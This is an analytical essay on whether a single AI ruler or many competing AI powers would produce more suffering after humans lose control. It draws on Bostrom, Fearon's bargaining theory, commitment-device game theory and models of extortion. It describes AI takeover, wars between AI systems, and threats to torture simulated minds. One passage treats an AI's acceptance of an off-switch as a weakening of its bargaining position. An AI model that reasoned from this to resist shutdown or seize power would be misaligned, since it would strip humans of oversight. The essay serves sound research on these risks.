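# Singleton versus multipolar AI successor civilizations: expected suffering from conflict

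## The question: one ruling power or many after humanity

AI systems may one day replace humans as the decisive power on Earth and in whatever parts of space their machines can reach. The result would be a *successor civilization*. One AI system might govern all of it, or many might share it, each with its own goals and none able to rule the rest. Philosophers and economists have asked which arrangement would be safer for humans. A smaller group of researchers, most of whom regard preventing suffering as an urgent moral task, asks which would contain more suffering. AI systems that share power might go to war, make coercive threats or enter arms races. A single ruler might remove those dangers, but everything would then depend on its values, which could be mistaken or cruel.

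After humanity, a single AI system might control the solar system and the nearest stars. It would have no rivals and need few weapons. Billions of digital minds would work for it, and whether they lived well or badly would depend on what it wanted and whether it took their experiences into account. Alternatively, several thousand AI systems might control the same territory. They would mostly trade with each other, but all of them would keep weapons because the others did. Occasionally, one would threaten another with something the other dreaded, the other would refuse to give in, and the first would carry out the threat.

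In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik expects humans to lose power even if AI improves gradually, because they will eventually be unable to keep up with the speed of AI thinking. Decisions will then pass to AI systems that humans trust, to uploads (human minds copied into computers), or to a mixture of the two. Several such systems might balance one another's power, at least for a while.

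### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) called the first kind of future a *singleton*, meaning a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Most importantly, a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

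The definition is deliberately broad. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than the best humans) that nobody could threaten or thwart. Bostrom even allows for a singleton without a ruler in the ordinary sense. One example is a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check who complies, outsiders do better by joining, so the code spreads to everyone. If its rules cover enough to coordinate the whole world's conduct, the code and its followers together form the single agency.

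A singleton may contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent one might work almost unseen, guaranteeing security and otherwise leaving its inhabitants alone. They could still quarrel, compete and cheat one another, but they could not overthrow the agency at the top.

Whether a power is a singleton also depends on how close other powers are. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were close enough to interfere with it.

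### Degrees of division

A *multipolar* order has several top-level powers, none of which can control the others. In *The Polarity Problem*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw the same distinction for AI, between a single superintelligence shaping the future (a *unipolar* outcome) and several doing so through cooperation or conflict.

Real arrangements would fall along a range. Two hostile blocs are multipolar, and so is an oligopoly of a dozen AI systems. Millions of AI agents under a common law might look more divided than either, but they form a singleton if the law has an enforcer that none of them can resist. Otherwise they are multipolar. Agreements between factions that still disagree are harder to classify, because they provide the peace of a singleton only while they hold. Tomasik thinks that competition will eventually lead to a singleton, either because one faction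 wins or because the factions reach a stable deal, but he adds that a deal between factions that still disagree could break down later.

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, partly because human societies have grown from bands into chiefdoms, states and international bodies. Tomasik's reason for expecting one is that an AI with central authority, unlike a king, can reprogram its servants to want to obey, so it is unlikely to lose power through rebellion.

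In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model, the first AI system able to attack its potential rivals does so as soon as it can, and the second survives only if its defence is ready in time. Let A be the time needed to prepare the attack, D the time needed to prepare the defence, and L the second system's lag behind the first. A single power results when A < L + D. If L averages 60 units of time, A 6 and D 3, a single power is nearly certain. If L averages 15 and A 30, with D unchanged, the probability drops to about 0.003. The result depends heavily on quantities that nobody can yet measure, and the model doesn't address which outcome would be worse. Answering that requires estimating how much suffering to expect if a singleton forms and how much if power stays divided.

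### Suffering on a cosmic scale

An *s-risk*, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group whose main aim is to reduce such risks, gives this definition in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). "Significant" means significant relative to the suffering we should expect in the future and could do something about. Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than all current suffering, so today's factory farming does not qualify.

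The definition of an s-risk counts only suffering, regardless of how much happiness exists alongside it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's own example, an event that created 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones would be an s-risk, even though most people might still think that future splendid overall. The threshold is therefore easier to meet than the word "risk" suggests. When the Center posted the preface to its research agenda on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that a somewhat wiser humanity which settled many planets, each with about as much misery as Earth, would seem to qualify. Any large enough civilization, singleton or multipolar, could meet the threshold, so comparing the two requires estimating how much suffering each would contain.

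Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. *Agential* suffering is caused on purpose by an agent, from cruelty or to carry out a threat. *Incidental* suffering is a by-product of an agent pursuing some other goal. Factory farming is the usual small-scale example, since the cheapest way to produce meat makes animals suffer even though nobody needs them to. An AI civilization might run digital workers under comparable conditions, or simulate minds in detail to predict how other agents will behave, and the simulated minds might feel pain. *Natural* suffering, the third category, involves no powerful agent, as with wild animals on distant planets.

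A ruler that enjoys cruelty causes agential suffering, while one that is merely indifferent causes incidental suffering. War can cause both. An AI system might torture simulated minds because its opponent refused a demand, which is agential suffering, or work sentient labourers to exhaustion to build weapons, which is incidental.

Researchers disagree about which kind deserves more worry. The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that several agential s-risks are among the largest, and in its agenda it singles out threats by powerful AI systems, or by humans with AI help, against altruistic values. This is a judgement about priorities, and the group states in its overview of conflict research that it assumes catastrophic conflict is likely enough to matter. In the discussion under the agenda, one commenter agreed that conflict and threats were the most plausible route to s-risks, because an AI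 indifferent to humans could do without them and would have little reason to want them to suffer. Another replied that indifference is enough. If an intergalactic civilization devoted 0.01 per cent of its resources to programs that happened to contain suffering, such as simulations of nature, the resulting suffering could far exceed any in Earth's history. The disagreement matters to the choice between one power and many because a singleton could end threats and still run the simulations.

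### Expected suffering

*Expected suffering* is the amount of suffering in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, added up over all outcomes. Suppose a single ruler has a 1 in 100 chance of holding values that lead to 1,000 units of suffering, and otherwise causes 1 unit. Its expected suffering is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 11 units. If many competing powers would cause 8 units for certain, the single ruler is the worse choice in expectation, even though it would cause less suffering 99 times in 100. If its chance of holding bad values were halved, its expected suffering would fall to about 6 units, and it would be the better choice.

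These numbers only illustrate the method, but they show how much a small probability of a terrible outcome can determine the result. The literature also describes s-risks as unlikely but terrible. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, guesses that they are very unlikely, much less likely than human extinction, but adds that it is hard to know because so few people study them. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, likewise considers the worst of them much less likely than extinction, and argues that they matter because some futures could be far worse than typical ones. Such outcomes are possible with either one ruling power or many, since a singleton might be sadistic and a war among many powers might end with someone carrying out threats on an enormous scale.

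### Bostrom's two claims

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it can solve coordination problems that may be beyond any collection of independent powers. One is the arms race, which is expensive even if no war follows. Another is the race to colonize space. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson which predicts that, without a singleton, competing colonizers would use up the resources of space as they race to get ahead. A third problem is that when agents compete freely, evolution favors the traits that help their bearers multiply, whether or not those traits are good. A singleton could change which traits spread. Bostrom also hopes that a singleton set up in advance could prevent one state or clique from seizing a decisive technology and using it against everyone else.

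Not all of these gains reduce suffering. A colonization race wastes matter and energy, but wasted resources cannot support miserable minds. A singleton that saves those resources can use more of them for its own purposes, and whether that is good depends on what the purposes are. The link between conflict and suffering is much more direct for war and threats, where an agent can use harm to others to get its way.

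Despite these advantages, Bostrom's central worry is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, because "all the eggs are in one basket." In a divided world, a state with a ruinous system may fall behind its competitors. Its people may emigrate, its neighbours may invade, and its reformers can copy more successful societies. None of this can happen to a bad singleton, because it has no neighbours. Bostrom also suggests that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could make a singleton permanently stable, and these would protect a cruel regime as well as a kind one.

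That leaves two claims to test. One is that a single power would prevent harms that many powers would inflict on each other and on bystanders. The other is that a single power with bad values would make everything within its reach bad, with nobody left to correct it. Both may well be true, in which case the answer depends on how often and how badly each arrangement fails, and on whether dividing power protects the beings who would suffer.

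### Human survival is a different question

Sotala and Gloor observe that most discussion of superintelligent AI has concerned extinction, or a future in which some form of humanity survives but an AI's values prevail. If the concern is humanity's fate, there is a reasonable case for many powers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI system has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. With one ruler, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a friendly one. With a large population of AI systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and humans might also gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the multipolar outcome. They concede that long wars between AI systems could cause civilian casualties among humans, and that they might prefer a single ruler if such wars were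 likely enough.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches a similar ranking with a different argument. In this model, a superintelligence values humans only for what they produce. If humans can flee to a rival, it takes less from them, because taking too much would drive them away. A monopolist doesn't have this constraint, but a patient one still leaves humans enough to keep producing. Humans then fare worse than under competition, but better than if it took everything.

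These protections depend on bargaining power. Thompson's humans make something that the AI wants, and they can leave or threaten to stop work. A digital mind may be unable to do either if its owner created it, runs it on the owner's hardware and can copy or rewrite it at will. Competition between owners doesn't give such a mind a way to leave, and may push each owner to get more work out of their digital minds for less.

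The AI systems that make up the friendly tenth in the other argument may be what keeps humans alive. But they also care about suffering, and the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that when only one side in a conflict is compassionate, the other can extort it by threatening terrible outcomes. Humans could therefore survive because of these systems, but in a world where other powers can exploit the systems' compassion. A lone indifferent AI might kill every human, and it would then have nobody left to extort. Any suffering in its domain would be incidental, in its workers or its simulations, and there might be a great deal or very little.

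A single ruling power could also cause more suffering than several would. If power were shared, friendly AI systems might use their portion to protect minds that a single indifferent ruler would neglect. A single cruel ruler could keep humans alive to hurt them. DiGiovanni argues that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks, partly because an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life widely without doing much about the suffering in it. Tomasik, writing for readers who care most about preventing suffering, left open whether a rogue AI in control of Earth would cause more expected suffering than the alternatives.

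## Why rational AI agents might still go to war

How much suffering a divided civilization would cause depends partly on how often its powers would fight. They have good reason to avoid war, because it destroys things they could have shared. If they can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that division beforehand and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Human states have always had the same reason to avoid war, and they have fought anyway. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked how rational governments could still go to war, and much of the research on conflict between AI systems starts from his answers.

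### A settlement that both sides prefer

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, want the same prize, such as a stock of computing hardware that they could split in any proportion. The whole prize is worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins it all with probability p, and B wins it all with probability 1 − p. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, whoever wins. On average, then, A gets p − a from a war and B gets 1 − p − b.

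Now suppose A takes a share x peacefully and leaves the rest to B. A prefers this to war if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, or equivalently if x is less than p + b. Any share between p − a and p + b is therefore better for both than fighting, and Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*. If A's chance of winning, p, is 0.6 and a and b are both 0.1, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Its width is a + b, the total that the two sides lose by fighting, so more destructive weapons widen the range of settlements that both prefer to war.

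Fearon's result requires only that both sides recognize there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is, that neither side is risk-seeking, and that the prize can be divided. Neither side has to be kind, but the costs a and b include only what A and B themselves care about. If a war would torture a billion simulated minds and neither A nor B cared, the torture would give them no extra reason to settle.

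Fearon points out that anarchy allows states to attack each other but doesn't explain why they would fight when a bargain would do them less harm. For A and B to go to war, something besides the lack of an authority above them must stop them from finding a settlement in the range, or from trusting each other to keep it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton looks for such obstacles between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AI systems with broadly human abilities). Clifton calls a conflict *costly* if everyone involved would have preferred some other available outcome. Clifton argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, rational agents end up in costly conflict only because they have private information, cannot commit to a peaceful settlement, or fail to coordinate.

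### Hidden strength and resolve

In Fearon's model of private information, A makes a demand and B either accepts it or fights. Suppose again that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and suffer losses of 0.1, so that war is worth 0.5 to it. A doesn't know how large B's losses would be. It thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that they would be only 0.05, in which case B will let A have up to 0.65. Otherwise they would be 0.3, and B will let A have up to 0.9.

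If A demands a share of 0.65, B accepts whether war would hurt it a lot or a little, so A gets 0.65 for certain. If A demands 0.9, there is a 75 per cent chance that B accepts and a 25 per cent chance that B is the tougher kind, which war would hurt less, and fights. War is worth 0.5 to A, so the larger demand is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average, and A accepts the risk. A would demand 0.65 only if it thought the chance of facing the tougher kind of B was above 62.5 per cent. If war does follow, both sides do worse than they would have if A had taken any share between 0.5 and 0.65.

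B cannot prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would announce the same thing if its cost were high. Fearon proves that, as long as A doesn't choose its demands at random, announcements alone change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. B can persuade A only by doing something it would not dare to do if its cost were high, such as mobilizing its forces, and this may itself start the war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders dismissed such warnings as bluster, since Russia had reason to give them whether or not it would fight.

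Strength is as hard to communicate as resolve. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at about even. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate without explaining how it planned to fight, which would have made the plan less effective. Such disagreements can remove the bargaining range. In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100, a war would cost each of them $20, and both are sure they would win. Neither will accept less than $80, so no division satisfies both.

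Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects disagreements about who would win a war to be unusually common between humans and AI systems of comparable power. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and nobody knows how to convert an AI system's test score into its chance of winning a war. An AI system's inner workings are also hard to understand, and it might interpret the same evidence differently from humans. Many humans might also refuse to believe that AI systems could be serious opponents, and so put their own chance of victory near 100%.

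Two AI systems that had already displaced humanity would have only some of these problems. They might reason alike and run on similar hardware, and they could simulate a war before fighting it. But they would be using weapons that nobody had used before, and each would still gain by exaggerating its strength.

Private information explains why wars start better than why they last. Powell (2006) notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that each side gradually learns from fighting how strong and determined the other is, so a war caused only by private information should end once both have learned enough. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Long wars are likely to cause much more suffering than short ones, so obstacles to peace that remain when both sides are well informed may contribute more to expected suffering than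 private information does.

### When one side is growing stronger

A settlement is worth little if one side will soon be able to overturn it. Suppose A and B must divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and A is gaining strength, so its probability of winning a war rises from p₁ in the first period to p₂ in the second. Whoever wins a war in the first period takes both prizes, and a war lowers B's total payoff by b.

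If B attacks in the first period, it can expect 2(1 − p₁) − b. If it waits, A will demand p₂ + b in the second period, because that is the most B would concede rather than fight, and B will get only 1 − p₂ − b. A can try to make waiting more attractive by giving B a larger share of the first prize. But even if A gives B all of it, B's total from waiting is only 2 − p₂ − b. B therefore attacks if

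2(1 − p₁) − b > 2 − p₂ − b, which simplifies to p₂ > 2p₁.

B's cost of war, b, drops out of the condition because B loses b whether it attacks or waits. If B waits, A extracts an extra b in the second period, since B will concede that much to avoid war.

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war takes all the remaining prizes. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 in the first period to 0.7 in the second. B expects 1.3 from attacking now and at most 1.2 from waiting, so it attacks. Both would have done better under an agreement that gave A 0.3 of the prize in each period, since B would have received 1.4 instead of 1.3 and A would have received 0.6 instead of 0.5. But B knows that A will demand 0.8 once it is strong enough, whatever it promises today. If A's chance were going to rise only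 to 0.5, A could still prevent war by leaving B at least 0.9 of the first prize.

Fearon's own version has no final period, and both sides value each period at δ times the one before, with δ between 0 and 1. B attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)². If δ is 0.9 and war would harm B as much as losing one period's whole prize, B attacks when A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to just 0.35. The threshold is low because A can compensate B only in the first period, while B's losses continue forever. As δ approaches 1, almost any sudden gain in A's strength leads B to attack. AI systems that expect to last for millions of years and care about the distant future might have a δ very close to 1.

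In this model, B attacks because it expects to dislike the peace that a stronger A would impose, not because it fears that A will attack it later. Both sides understand each other perfectly, so better intelligence or franker diplomacy would not prevent the war.

Goldstein thinks that AI progress will produce such shifts in power. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gaining an ability abruptly, and they may eventually improve themselves. Sudden gains are especially dangerous, because a side that grows stronger gradually can make concessions along the way. Humans and AI systems might also have to bargain over the sources of power. An AI system that accepts an off-switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, as do humans who let it improve itself. Compromise doesn't solve this, since even a smaller concession shifts some power. AI systems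 would face the same problems with one another after humans had lost control, as long as some could still improve faster than others.

A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked by surprise, but with probability 0.45 if B attacked by surprise. If fighting would also lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of what they are dividing, A will keep the peace only if its share is above 0.65, and B only if A's share is below 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to cause a war by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. A first-strike advantage is more likely to narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept, which makes it easier for other mistakes to lead to war.

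War can also start because deterrence is expensive. Powell points out that if two states must keep arming forever to deter each other, one may spend less by fighting once to remove the threat. This would give the members of a divided civilization a reason to fight over who becomes its single ruler, even if none was growing faster than the rest.

### Prizes that cannot be shared and fights that nobody planned

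Some disputes seem to allow no compromise, because only one AI system can control a particular launch site or hold the master key to a network. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war in principle, but finds the explanation unconvincing in practice, because the sides can usually take turns, or the side that gets control can compensate the other with something else.

They can also draw lots. Suppose A and B, with the same chances and costs as at the start, hold a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6. A then expects 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would get from war, and B expects 0.4 instead of 0.3, so both should agree. But if B loses, it gets nothing, and it can still expect 0.3 from fighting. Powell concludes that an indivisible prize doesn't eliminate the bargaining range. The two sides go to war because neither can promise to accept losing the lottery.

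Even agents that could keep such promises may fail to agree on which ones to make. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If each thinks the other will probably swerve, both drive on and crash, even though each acted sensibly given what it expected. In Clifton's main example, two agents have each committed to demands the other will not meet.

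Coordination can also fail once a war is under way. Goldstein gives an example in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If they choose differently, the side that chose limited war gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best to choose limited war if it knows the other will, but it should choose total war if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

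Human armies have often relied on obvious limits that both sides recognize without negotiating, such as a coastline, a ban on poison gas, or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These limits work partly because each side has similar things to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities to protect, and their data centres may stand inside human cities, so Goldstein fears that a war between humans and AI systems would escalate towards total war. Goldstein proposes, among other remedies, giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. Two AI systems would at least have similar things to lose, but whether they would recognize the same limits depends on how similarly they think, and they would have no centuries of shared custom to rely on.

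### Agents that don't mind fighting

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides want to avoid war, but Clifton also considers agents that don't count conflict as a loss. A purely spiteful agent wants to make another agent's outcome as bad as possible, so it has no reason to accept a deal that helps them both. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than settle for less than the deal it wanted. If two unforgiving agents want different deals, they will fight, and neither will regard the result as a mistake.

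Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder forms would also make war more probable. If A and B, with the original numbers, each value a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain for themselves, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. If they value the two equally, the range disappears. A narrower range leaves less room for error about the opponent's strength, and a smaller shift in power can rule out every settlement.

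AI systems could acquire such preferences from training that rewards them for outperforming rivals. They might also learn them from humans by mistake. People often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, even when a deal would help both, and an AI inferring their values from their behaviour could mistake this error for spite. Clifton notes that inferring values is especially hard in such situations because the AI must also work out what each person believed about the others.

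### Inspectable copies and jointly built successors

AI systems may be able to prove things that human governments can only assert. An AI could let its opponent examine copies of it until the opponent understood its commitments. Two AI systems could also agree on a treaty and build a new system whose only goal was to carry it out, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". These methods could let an AI show how strong it was and bind its future self to a bargain, neither of which the agents in Fearon's models can do.

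Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, worked out how much such commitments could achieve if they were perfect. In their model, each player hands its decision to a device, such as a lawyer or a computer program, which can respond to the other player's device. In one example, a divorcing couple can hire flexible or tough lawyers. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other spouse has also hired a flexible one, and is aggressive otherwise. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can gain by switching.

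Each player's commitment device responds to which device the other player chose, not to that device's final decision. If the devices responded to each other's decisions, they might never settle on one, like two shops that each promise to undercut the other's price by $50. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in any two-player game with finitely many moves and known payoffs, a suitable set of devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. "Support" means that neither player would gain by changing its device alone. Each player can also decline to commit and play the original game.

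The devices can often support mutual fighting as an outcome. In another example, two players get 2 each if both fight. If only one gives way, it gets nothing and the other gets 10. Devices that hold a fair lottery over who gives way can bring both players an average of 5, but if both have settled on fighting, neither can do better by changing course alone. The theorem therefore proves that a peaceful agreement is available, but not that the players will choose the same one, or any at all.

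Kalai and colleagues also assume that players have no important private information. Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) allowed for private information but covered only agreements under which no player would gain by lying about what it knew. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) removed this restriction by letting players prove their private information to chosen opponents.

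They illustrate the problem with a country that has a strong army and a weak point in its defences. Its opponent underestimates the army and makes an unacceptable offer. The country could invite inspectors to see how strong it is, but the inspectors would also discover the weak point, which the opponent could then attack. It keeps them out, and the two go to war. With DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices, the country could disclose everything on condition that the opponent's device already bound the opponent to a fair settlement and to not exploiting the weak point. Without that commitment, the opponent would learn nothing.

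DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players with such devices can support any outcome that gives each player, given what it privately knows, at least as much as it could expect if the others set out to punish it. This includes every such outcome for which no available alternative is better for everyone. They also describe a program that could replace these devices by simulating the other players' programs. It occasionally cooperates without checking, which keeps the programs from simulating each other forever. If it does so with 1 per cent probability, a player who cheats can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

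The proofs depend on demanding assumptions. Players must be unable to fake what they disclose, must share a trustworthy source of random numbers, and must be sure that their opponents will act as their programs specify. In practice, an AI that hands over its source code might reveal its secrets along with its commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AI systems in a sealed box, where they could inspect each other and send out only what both had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents. In 2023 they judged that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough, and warned that AI systems trained separately might be unable to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the same practical objection to schemes that require agents to reveal their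 strategies or source code.

### Why AI agents might fail to use these tools

Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might still fight despite such tools. First, several AI systems may be competing as they rise to power. Building a more transparent successor may take time and resources, and an AI that does so could fall fatally behind a rival that builds weapons instead. Second, early AI systems could be able to start a devastating war well before they can redesign themselves or understand an opponent's code. Until then, they might be little better than humans at making credible promises.

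Both of these problems might go away as AI systems mature, if they survive that long without a catastrophic war. Clifton's remaining reason could apply to a civilization of any age. A vast AI civilization's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that another civilization could discover it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. Even then, the other civilization might be unable to verify that the information it received was real. This matters for a comparison with a singleton, because a divided civilization might have to keep the peace for billions of years.

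Improving an AI's ability to make credible commitments could increase the total losses from conflict before it reduced them. Clifton reports that some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's game-theoretic models have this result. An AI that becomes somewhat better at making credible commitments may commit more often to carrying out threats. Even perfect credibility cannot prevent two agents from committing to incompatible demands, since each may have to commit before it knows what the other has done.

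## Extortion: why threats pay and why some are carried out

An AI system that can prove it will keep a treaty may also be able to prove that it will hurt someone if it doesn't get its way. War causes suffering mostly as a by-product, but a threatener chooses a harm because the target would hate it. If the target hates suffering, the threatener has a reason to cause it.

### Threats and trades

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a case of extortion in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Bob cares a lot about how others treat animals, and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. If Bob gives in, he loses the resources. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably prefer that Alice had never existed, whereas in an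 ordinary trade each side is glad that the other exists.

As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, Bob and Alice both do better if he pays than if she carries out the threat, so they can haggle over the price like a buyer and a seller. The payoffs alone therefore don't distinguish extortion from trade. The distinction depends on a baseline, which is what would have happened if each party had simply pursued its own goals. A trade leaves both parties better off than the baseline, while extortion leaves the target worse off.

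Whether Bob would prefer that Alice had never existed is a good first test for extortion, but it sometimes gives the wrong answer. A rival who reaches an asteroid first leaves Bob worse off without threatening anyone. A longtime trading partner who makes one threat may still have done Bob more good than harm. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Elhauge (2016) proposes a narrower test for blackmail and for contracts signed under pressure. A threat is coercive if the threatener would not have done the threatened act had threats been impossible. The rival did not coerce Bob, because it wanted the asteroid anyway. Alice's threat is coercive because she would mistreat animals only to put pressure on Bob.

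Trade and extortion can be hard to tell apart. Suppose Alice runs a million digital workers in misery because that is the cheapest way to run them. If Bob pays her to improve their conditions, that is a trade, and it reduces suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse count such deals among the main attractions of a world with many powers, since a minority that cares about digital minds could buy them better lives at little cost. But suppose Alice notices how much Bob will pay and creates a second million miserable workers whom she doesn't need. Bob's payment would look the same, but these workers would exist only because Alice expects him to pay for their relief. If compassionate agents are known to pay for relief, others have a reason to create suffering so that they can be paid to stop it.

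### What a threatener stands to gain

Suppose Alice demands something worth x to her. If Bob refuses, she carries out the threat at a cost of k to herself, and it causes D units of suffering. She thinks that Bob will refuse with probability q. On average she gains (1 − q)x from the chance that he gives in and loses qk from the chance that he refuses, so the threat pays if

(1 − q)x > qk.

The expected suffering from each threat is qD.

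If x is 10, k is 1, q is 0.2 and D is 50, Alice expects to gain 0.8 × 10 = 8 and lose 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, for a net gain of 7.8. The expected suffering is 0.2 × 50 = 10 units. Alice would be willing to make the threat even if the suffering were a thousand times greater, because D doesn't appear in her calculation.

With these numbers, Alice gains on average from making the threat until Bob's chance of refusing reaches 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Up to that point, expected suffering rises with his chance of refusing. If Bob refuses 90 per cent of the time, Alice still gains 0.1 on average, and the expected suffering from each threat is 45 units instead of 10. Above 91 per cent, she loses on average, so a calculating Alice stops making the threat. Moderate resistance can therefore be worse for the victims than either weak resistance or near-certain refusal.

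Alice may also gain by making the threat more severe. Suppose that spending 2 instead of 1 on carrying out the threat would raise D from 50 to 500, and that this lowers Bob's chance of refusing from 20 to 5 per cent. Her expected gain rises from 7.8 to 9.4, but the expected suffering also rises, from 10 units to 25, even though Bob refuses less often.

If Bob would lose 10 units of resources by giving in, and he minds each unit of suffering as much as losing one unit of resources, he should give in whenever he thinks Alice is more than 20 per cent (10/50) likely to carry out the threat, so she doesn't need to convince him that she certainly will.

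### Why compassion attracts threats

Threateners look for a harm that they can inflict with few resources and that would be terrible for the target. Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob likes, or to withhold something good she could easily produce. MacAskill and Moorhouse say in the notes to their essay, collected in MacAskill (2025), *Better Futures*, that these threats worry them less, because threatening to cause a specific harm generally gives more leverage for the same resources.

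A selfish target is harder to threaten in this way. To hurt it, Alice has to reach its body, its data centres or its wealth, all of which it can defend. If Bob cares about suffering wherever it occurs, Alice can threaten to cause it on her own computers, behind her own defences. A selfish target also has a limited amount to lose. But if Bob considers the suffering of a billion minds a thousand times as bad as that of a million, Alice has a reason to threaten the billion.

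Compassionate agents may be less willing to make threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such agents could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody carried out a threat. Those resources might otherwise have gone to protecting digital minds, so successful extortion can also increase suffering indirectly.

Bob would be safer if Alice didn't know what he cared about. But the inspections that might let two AI systems trust each other's peaceful intentions could also reveal their compassion. Bob would also be safe if he had nothing to give, since Alice would gain nothing by threatening him.

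### What more powers would change

A single power has no equals to threaten it. With n powers, there are n(n − 1) ways to choose a threatener and a target, which gives 2 for two powers, 90 for ten, and 999,000 for a thousand. Most of these pairs would be harmless, because extortion of this kind requires a ruthless threatener and a compassionate target. If a tenth of the powers were ruthless and another tenth compassionate, there would be one dangerous pair among ten powers and 10,000 among a thousand.

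Expected suffering might grow more slowly than the number of pairs of powers. If a thousand powers share the resources that ten used to hold, each has a hundredth as much to spend on threats and a hundredth as much to lose. Ruthless powers would hold a tenth of all resources in either case. Dividing power further could therefore lead to many more threats, each much smaller.

The more powers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is ruthless. If each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being ruthless, the chance that at least one is ruthless is about 0.1 per cent among ten powers and 63 per cent among 10,000. This matters most if one power can do enormous damage alone. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives the example of a ruler who threatens to destroy the universe unless the others make concessions. Its "wild guess" is that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million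 rulers would destroy a great deal of value, deliberately or by taking that risk. The essay describes it as somewhat unlikely that any ruler could do this alone, and finds that adding rulers is beneficial up to about 10,000, because it also raises the chance that one is exceptionally good.

Those estimates assume that rulers differ as much as randomly chosen humans, but AI systems might differ far less. If a thousand of them were copies of one system, they would probably all be ruthless or all not, so having more of them would not raise the chance that at least one is ruthless or that at least one is not.

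Several threateners might also choose the same target. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls this a "threat auction", in which each makes a worse threat than the last to be paid first. The target cannot pay them all, so somebody may carry out a threat. The essay tentatively suggests that such auctions would not work well, because a target facing many demands has more reason to refuse every one.

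### Why anyone carries out a failed threat

Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing directly by hurting the animals, and she loses k if she does. If Bob knew that she would back down, he could ignore her. Her threat therefore works only if something will make her carry it out even when she would rather not. If something will, and Bob refuses anyway, the animals suffer.

Alice's threat might fail because she has misjudged Bob. She may think there is a 20 per cent chance he will refuse, although he has already decided never to pay. This is the problem of private information from Fearon's work on war, and announcements do little to solve it.

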